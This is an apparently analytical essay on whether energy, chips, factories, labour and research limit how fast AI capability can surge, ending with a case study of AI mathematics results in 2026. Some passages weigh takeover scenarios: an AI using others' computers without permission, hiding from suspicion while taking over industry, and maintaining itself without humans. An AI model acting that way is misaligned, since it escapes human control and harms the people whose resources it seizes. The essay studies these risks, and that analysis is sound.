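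Epoch AI defends this method against the objection that the future is too uncertain by noting that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. It admits to choosing successful examples. It also argues that even if nobody can model a superintelligence, researchers could model a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. The method is less useful for showing that a technology can't be built that quickly, because smarter AIs might succeed where expert-level ones would fail.

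Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, which studies energy in an economy with abundant robot labour. It starts from the energy payback time, the time a power system takes to generate the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Solar panels can't multiply faster than this allows, even if everything else is free.

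Current solar installations take about a year to pay back their energy, largely because manufacturers build them to survive for 25 years. Binder designs a system to last for one. The panels are thin plastic films that robots roll out across the ground, with batteries made mostly from iron ore. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the payback time falls to 10.4 days. The doubling time gets longer as Binder counts more of the costs:

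| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the power system | About 7 days |
| Also energy to build the factories | 13 days |
| Also processing and construction delays | 16 days |

All of Binder's designs double in about ten days to a month, even with up to 12 days of transport and other dead time at each link in the supply chain. At 16 days per doubling, a one-gigawatt system would take about seven and a half months to reach the 18 terawatts the world now uses. This design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

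If this is right, today's power supply grows slowly more because of human labour and long-lived equipment than because of physics. That weakens premise 3, that the inputs grow slowly, but only once the robots and factories exist. Binder also warns that robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels and may hold back growth more than energy does. A commenter who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), wrote that this work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

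A doubling time also leaves out the time needed to develop the system. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances before the system starts to double, and how quickly AI could make those advances depends partly on how long tests take. For example, one catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, or 8,760 hours, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. Proving its lifetime directly would take a year, and a failure in month eleven would mean starting again.

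In this case a builder might not need to wait for long durability tests, because rapid growth makes short-lived equipment acceptable. A system that failed after three months would already have generated more than eight times the energy needed to build it. Binder calculates that a simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency only from about 55 to 50 percent. Accepting a short life wouldn't work for a bridge or a vaccine, where an early failure could kill people.

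Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without new technology. Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about people. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace human workers, whereas Cowen expects people to remain in the process as its slowest part.

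## Could an AI use systems that already exist?

Binder's robot economy can't start doubling until somebody builds the first robots and factories. The existing-systems objection to premise 3 is that an AI or its owner could instead use the world's current chips, factories, laboratories, workers and published research.

### The chips that trained the model

A company can copy a trained model without retraining it, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes this. The company can run the first copies on the chips it used for training.

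Two standard approximations give the number of copies. Let N be the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens in its training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or 6ND in all. Generating text takes only about two, or 2N for each token, because the model no longer has to work out how to adjust its parameters. In the time that the training run took, the same hardware could therefore generate

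6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Its chips could then generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. At 50 tokens a second for each copy, that is roughly 100,000 copies.

The size of the model cancels out, so the number of copies depends only on the amount of training text, the length of the run and the speed of each copy. The cost of running a model is proportional to its size, as *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) points out, so a company that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives the example of Qwen2-0.5B, a small Chinese model trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the amount that would have made the best use of the training compute. For a fixed training budget, halving the size of the model doubles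 both the training text and the number of copies.

The real number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train models. At a fifth of the efficiency, the company could run 20,000 copies, each producing 4.3 million tokens a day. At Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day of work, they could do the work of about 170,000 researchers, if the model were good enough. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future, describes 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each working at 60 times human speed.

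Longer reasoning can make each copy more capable, but it reduces the number of copies the company can run on the same chips. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites an estimate that a model using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can match one trained with about 100 times more compute. If the company used its chips this way, it could run only 20 to 200 copies instead of 20,000.

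### What the chips were doing before

According to *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), companies mostly serve users on the same kinds of chips they bought for training, so they can switch chips between training and serving without new equipment. But few of those chips are idle. When a training run ends, the company usually wants them for experiments, paying customers or the next model.

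The price of generated text gives a rough estimate of the revenue the company would lose by reassigning chips. At $15 per million tokens, the price in Mechanize's example, 45 trillion tokens would sell for $675 million, less than 4 percent of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. Reassigning chips is therefore expensive when demand is high, but a large company could afford it and do it quickly.

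This is a serious problem for premise 3, though a company can do it only once. Extra copies make a spike more consequential and may bring the next improvement sooner, but they don't make the model itself more capable, and if they do AI research, they compete with their own experiments for compute. An AI might also use other people's computers without permission, but this would add hardware only until the owners noticed and stopped it.

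### A much cheaper kind of AI

Existing hardware could run much more AI if each system needed less of it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for superintelligence and that somebody will eventually find a far more efficient one. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run an AI as capable and as fast as a person, and could also train it from scratch.

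The main evidence is the human brain. Its basic design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people have used that same design to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns, so Byrnes thinks at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new AI would take about 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips could do that in just over three weeks. Byrnes also expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence, which would take at most two years. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance would then be so low that takeoff would be fast even if AI did none of the research.

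If this is right, the first such AI would appear in a world with enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. Byrnes uses the term "free energy" for opportunities nobody has exploited yet, such as profitable businesses nobody has started and chips whose rental price nobody has bid up. The amount of free energy depends on who is looking for it, because a superintelligence might find a lot of profit in a market where a person would find no easy profit.

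A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* makes several objections:

- Developers would build weaker versions first, and could combine them with language models, so progress would be more gradual.
- A simple core idea doesn't guarantee quick results. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but they still took years of research.
- Go programs needed perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute to get from the level of a skilled player to far beyond any human.
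- Early versions might need 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and closing that gap would take time.

The last objection is the most important because it allows for a slow takeoff even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm. But existing data centres weaken it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts human learning at about 10²⁴ operations, 50 times Byrnes's figure for training. A one-gigawatt site of Rubin chips running at full speed could do a thousand times as many, 10²⁷, in about a week. The commenter acknowledges that data centres built for language models would make scaling up easier.

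So energy and chips would do little to slow the first such AI, even if Byrnes is far too optimistic about efficiency. The scenario depends much more on whether the algorithm exists and how soon someone finds it, and *Foom & Doom 1* offers little evidence about either. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years but says nobody knows. He also predicts that language models will remain a useful but ordinary research tool. The jump in AI's mathematical ability during 2026 counts against that prediction, though it doesn't rule out a more efficient kind of AI.

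### Converting factories

Chips can switch from one job to another in minutes, but factories are more specialised. The American car industry in the Second World War is the usual example of how fast they can change. Civilian car production stopped within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and by mid-1942 manufacturers were producing trucks, tanks and aircraft parts. Time reported that after six months of war the industry had $14 billion of military orders, equal to three years of peacetime production.

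Engineers converted the car plants with almost no new machine tools, even though the new products were harder to make. A connecting rod for an Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations, compared with 25 for one in a Cadillac car engine, according to Geschelin's wartime engineering paper *Conversion for War*. Some companies also had a head start. Hudson was working on arms contracts long before car production ended, according to the caption of Detroit Public Library's *Hudson plant after conversion to war production*.

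Reaching full output took much longer. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in April 1941, and the first B-24 flew out in September 1942, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The plant did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until April 1944, three years after construction began, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Ford built the plant on farmland, so it reused its managers, engineers and production methods rather than an old factory.

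US arms production peaked in late 1943, about two years after the country entered the war, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. In *The Decline of US Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) calculates that manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, or about 11 percent in total. He blames sudden changes in what factories made, among other causes.

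The government drove much of this. It paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expanding and converting aircraft production, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, an official history. Even so, *Arsenal in Transition*, a report from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, lists missing tooling, complex designs that kept changing and a lack of authority among the obstacles to converting the car industry. A private company or an AI would have even less authority.

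*AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent AI could convert factories about five times as fast as wartime America did. In the scenario, a company buys a tenth of American car factories, which might produce 100,000 robots a month. The American industry makes about a million cars a month, so this estimate assumes a robot is about as hard to build as a car. The company expects to be making a million robots a month within about five months. American arms production took two years to peak, and a fifth of that is about five months, so the forecast is at least consistent with the assumption.

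The assumption is hard to test. *AI 2027* suggests that AIs would track every delivery and tell workers by phone exactly which part to install. This could eliminate a lot of confusion and bad planning, but not the time it takes to make or ship a machine tool. A fivefold speed-up is possible only if such physical steps caused no more than a fifth of the wartime delay, and nobody seems to have measured their share.

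Binder is more cautious, partly because he assumes human-level AI and no new technology. In his model, the economy starts from today's factories, and total output takes several years to double because robots and the machine tools to build them are scarce. Investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction work, and factories might hire more people during the boom. Robot production would still grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

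Existing chip factories offer a quicker option because they can be adapted to make better chips. Forethought estimates that putting a new chip technology into existing factories and producing a stock of chips would take many months, compared with years for new factories. It thinks better chip technology could improve computing about 100-fold before engineers need a fundamentally different approach. Existing factories therefore weaken premise 3 for a takeoff lasting years, but they would be too slow to matter in one lasting weeks.

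### Hiring people

An AI without robots could pay people to do physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Cotra thinks this will probably be possible within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years. But Lee agrees that AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

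Lee thinks such an economy would need tens of millions of people, because the jobs that machines can't do are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, somebody has to be there to do the last 1 percent of the work. Cotra suggests thousands might be enough. The number matters if an AI is trying to survive without the rest of humanity, but much less if it can buy what it needs from the existing economy. Hiring 10,000 people full-time at $30 an hour would cost about $600 million a year, which a large AI company could afford.

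Specialists are harder to hire in large numbers. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, it might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from failing. An AI that lacks this knowledge can't pass it on through an earpiece. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on these tasks, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

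An AI company can pay an existing laboratory to test its ideas, which saves the time needed to build one and train its staff. But each test still takes just as long.

### Research that nobody has combined

Published research is the easiest existing resource to draw on, since reading a paper doesn't use it up. Byrnes describes a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers about the details of the brain. He expects that once researchers understood roughly how the brain learns, they could quickly find any missing details in those papers and build them into AI.

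An AI could read the whole collection for about $22,500, assuming 15,000 tokens per paper (1.5 billion in total) and a price of $15 per million tokens. Deciding which findings are right and how they fit together would be harder. Byrnes himself notes that there are dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex, and that they all disagree. If the published evidence can't settle which is correct, somebody has to do new experiments. The commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* thinks it possible but unlikely that everything would come together quickly.

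The enzyme system that Claude found in an existing database suggests that such overlooked discoveries exist, although its function was still unknown and would take more laboratory work to determine. Nobody knows how many more there are. Today's models learned from a lot of published research during training, so some of the easy combinations may already have been found. In subjects with a large literature, the rest could still speed up the start of a spike.

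### Skills, suspicion and the rest of the economy

To use all these resources, an AI would need to negotiate, manage people and run a business. An AI with a capability spike in one narrow area might be bad at all three. Reed observes that AI companies have recently concentrated on coding and AI research, and Binder compares watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. A company that owns the AI can have its own managers and lawyers do this work, but an AI acting without people's knowledge would have to do it alone.

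Such an AI would also have to avoid attention. Kruel argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* that the AI could not trick people into building an advanced chip factory, because they would ask questions and soon become suspicious. He also argued that an AI could not make new computing hardware "without the whole economy of the world supporting it." Chip factories depend on suppliers of machines, chemicals and electricity, which have suppliers of their own. Taking over one factory would achieve little if its suppliers stopped cooperating.

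This argument applies strongly to a secret takeover of industry, but less strongly to a company that expands openly. Suppliers may want to cooperate if they expect to make money. In *AI 2027*, factory owners compete to work with the leading AI company, which can pay for the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. Competitors, regulators and the public would still see large purchases and might try to stop them.

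How much protection this offers depends on the field in which the spike occurs. A spike in manufacturing or drug development would require factories or laboratories, and outsiders would probably notice if a company bought many of them. For a spike in AI research, a company could start with the chips and staff it already has, and outsiders might not notice until it needed more hardware.

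## What does the 2026 leap in AI mathematics show?

Mathematics is a good test of the cost argument because a company can do it with the chips and staff it already has, without a laboratory, factory or regulator's approval. That leaves little to slow progress except the price of compute and information. If those two costs were enough to flatten a spike, AI should have improved slowly at mathematics.

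### Fourteen months

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated because it left almost no room to measure improvement.

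Test scores can make progress look more sudden than it is, because they rise sharply once models can handle the difficulty of most of the questions. Unsolved problems are a better guide, and progress on them was also abrupt. In spring 2025, mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). An expert might have found any one of the improvements in a few months.

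In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems set by specialists as a challenge and judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, followed in September. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. By 21 September the same model had resolved more than 100 open problems, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's mathematicians (*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*).

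On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

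Progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, shows how fast AI advanced on a single problem. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a function that determines how the prime numbers are spread out lie on one line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. In October, OpenAI's model ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip where they could have been. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a full proof.

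Few people expected this. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given AI a 10 percent chance of solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

On Bostrom's scale, a rise over 14 months is moderate rather than fast. It was still much too quick for anyone to plan and build a new chip factory in response.

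### Why checking is cheap

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but that can be a small job. OpenAI's October result on the Riemann zeros takes up a 199-page paper, but Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement is nine lines long.

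Checking a proof this way can be far quicker than reading it. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written. He released it on a Friday, and the next day independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted every step. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival 900-page draft written without AI. Williams reports that mathematicians were still working through it.

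Checking a mathematical result costs less than getting feedback in any laboratory science. This low cost makes automatic grading easy during training. After training, it also lets a company run many attempts at an open problem and keep only those that pass.

But automatic checking doesn't explain the whole leap. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. People had to check the rest, which is slower. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. It also didn't disclose in these announcements how much of the model's training relied on Lean.

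### What one answer costs

AI can now answer some difficult research questions very cheaply. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. Several of those answers seemed wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. At the $170 an hour that recruiters were offering condensed matter physicists, an eight-hour day of expert work would cost $1,360, more than 450 times as much.

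Open problems cost more to solve. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens at public prices, or about $200 each, not counting failed attempts at other problems.

For the October release, OpenAI also disclosed how often the model failed. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues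 very roughly estimate that this much compute costs between $100 and $1,000.

The model produced results on only about one problem in eleven. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole project cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem with a result. Some results cost much more. Leech and colleagues infer that the October result on the Riemann zeros used far more than three hours of compute, because it didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

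The Navier–Stokes proof is the most expensive answer with published figures. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working at the same time found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. The agents generated about 130 billion tokens on this problem and 300 billion on all the problems they tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share $6.5 million. The cost of running OpenAI's internal model is unknown, though Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also puts the compute at millions of dollars.

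| Task | Approximate cost per success |
|---|---|
| A day's calculation in theoretical physics | Under $3 |
| One of OpenAI's ten decade-old problems | $200, without failures |
| An average problem in the October release | $1,100 to $11,000, with failures |
| Navier–Stokes | $6.5 million |

These prices support premise 2, that the price rises steeply near the frontier. The Navier–Stokes proof cost about 30,000 times as much as one of the ten decade-old problems. A closer comparison is with a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, as part of the same effort. If all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, 176 times as many, even though OpenAI gave them the solution to the easier problem as a starting point.

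Yet the price was small for OpenAI. Even $15 million is less than 0.1% of the $19 billion it was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. Repeating such work should also get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a $6.5 million proof would cost about $100,000 after three years and about $1,600 after six.

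OpenAI did not publish the energy used for any of these results, but a rough upper limit can be estimated from prices. Electricity makes up 5 to 7 percent of the cost of renting compute. If the Navier–Stokes agents used $6.5 million of compute, their electricity cost at most about $455,000, which buys 5.7 gigawatt-hours at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data centre uses that much in less than six hours. By the same method, a $1,000 answer takes at most about 900 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in a month. These estimates would be too low if the internal model costs more to run than GPT-6 Astra's public price.

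### What the model cost

The cost of building the model is much less clear. OpenAI began training it on 28 August and had the Navier–Stokes proof eight days later, on 5 September. Its announcements leave out how many chips the training used, what it cost, and whether it started from an existing model. Given the speed, it seems likely that it did.

If the training had occupied an entire one-gigawatt data centre for those eight days, renting the compute would have cost roughly $220 million to $285 million. The site would have used 192 gigawatt-hours of electricity, more than 30 times the upper bound for the Navier–Stokes proof. The real figures could be much higher or lower.

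The cost of the results therefore depends on which spending is counted. Dividing OpenAI's entire projected research compute budget for 2026 among the 372 problems in the October release gives about $51 million per problem. That figure is too high, because the budget also pays for models that write code and serve customers. But $1,000 for a proof is too low, since nobody without such a model could have bought the proof at that price.

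The leap also followed a decade of investment. Genewein and colleagues report that spending on AI hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over that period, which compounds to about 9,500-fold, while the compute available per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, which compounds to nearly 60-fold. This case doesn't challenge premise 1, that ability requires energy, data and equipment. Premise 3 is that these inputs grow slowly, but a slow build-up of hardware can still produce a sudden rise in ability at one subject.

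OpenAI's September effort illustrates the gap in premise 3. The company started the first agents within about a day of hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. When the problem without viscosity was solved, it moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The company's stock of chips hardly changed in those four days, but the share working on one problem grew enormously.

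It is unknown how much of the leap came from better software rather than more hardware. If gw is right that OpenAI had built up a backlog of unused ideas and compute, part of the leap was a one-time gain from using it. Outsiders can't easily test this. When Epoch AI announced its own test on 68 problems posed by Erdős, it complained that AI companies had disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. Epoch AI gives each model $300 per problem and publishes all the code, which shows the cost of success but excludes the cost of training.

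### How narrow was the rise?

In a capability spike, performance on other tasks changes little, but mathematics did not improve in isolation. OpenAI's May result came from a general-purpose reasoning model rather than one trained specifically for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The same family of models did well on the physics calculations. Part of this may be transfer between subjects, but companies may also have trained directly on similar physics tasks, since a grader can check the answers.

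In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

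The lower score matters because real work seldom lets a model fail and try again unnoticed. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five tries in a row right only 86 percent of the time. In mathematics, a proof checker catches such errors and the model can start over. Still, a score of 96 percent on questions chosen because models had failed them suggests that the best models' weak points had improved too, so the exam shows an uneven rise more than an isolated spike.

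The gap is larger in office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

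A proof checker can't correct the models' weaknesses. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to grade itself would not have solved the problem. This fits Reed's argument that isolated AI researchers would struggle to judge their own progress. However, the evidence comes from one organisation with high standards, and a score of 82 percent does not suggest that progress was confined to mathematics.

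Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers may make models' abilities more uneven. If so, the mathematics results partly reflect where companies found training cheapest, and other fields could follow once someone finds a cheap way to grade answers in them.

### Crashing waves and a rising tide

According to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), earlier work from METR had found that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. The MIT researchers call such local surges "crashing waves" and smoother improvement across the board a "rising tide". They examined thousands of real-world tasks and found that AI was improving quickly, but mostly as a rising tide.

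The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model's odds doubled every year, it would take eight and a half years to go from 5 percent success to 95 percent, giving workers years of warning. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the odds rose from 1-to-19 to about 41-to-1 in 14 months, an increase of more than 700-fold. At that pace, going from 5 to 95 percent takes about a year.

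The MIT findings do not rule out narrow spikes like this one. If the economy consisted of 100 equally important tasks and AI's success rate at one of them jumped from 5 to 95 percent, the average across all 100 would rise by less than one percentage point. MIT FutureTech also published its summary in April 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results. Its evidence is more relevant to how soon AI will transform ordinary work than to whether AI's ability in one subject can surge. For someone worried about a spike in AI research, a surge in one subject may matter more than the average across all tasks.

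### An easy case for a fast rise

Costs did little to lower or slow this spike, but its effects outside mathematics have so far been small. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. One of those results, a striking theoretical improvement, is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which computers constantly use to process sound and images. The new method changes an exponent from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. Even with no extra overhead, that would save less than a hundred-billionth of the steps for a billion data points, so it may save almost no energy in practice.

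Aaronson expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas. That could take people a long time. Alpöge's attempt to turn the Riemann proof into readable mathematics passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Reading that many pages at 100 a day would take almost seven years. Aaronson acknowledges that AI could shorten the delay by finding simpler proofs or applying the results itself.

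Mathematics also has less physical friction than any other field. A correct proof is finished once it passes the checker, whereas the enzyme system that Claude found still needed laboratory work. The speed of the leap in mathematics is therefore closer to an upper limit for fields such as drug design than to their typical pace.

AI research is in between. Williams suggests that the breakthrough might foreshadow faster AI progress, because solving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation used to improve AI models, but adds that nobody knows. A model as good at AI research as Claude is at number theory would have many more ideas to try, but it would still need compute to test them.
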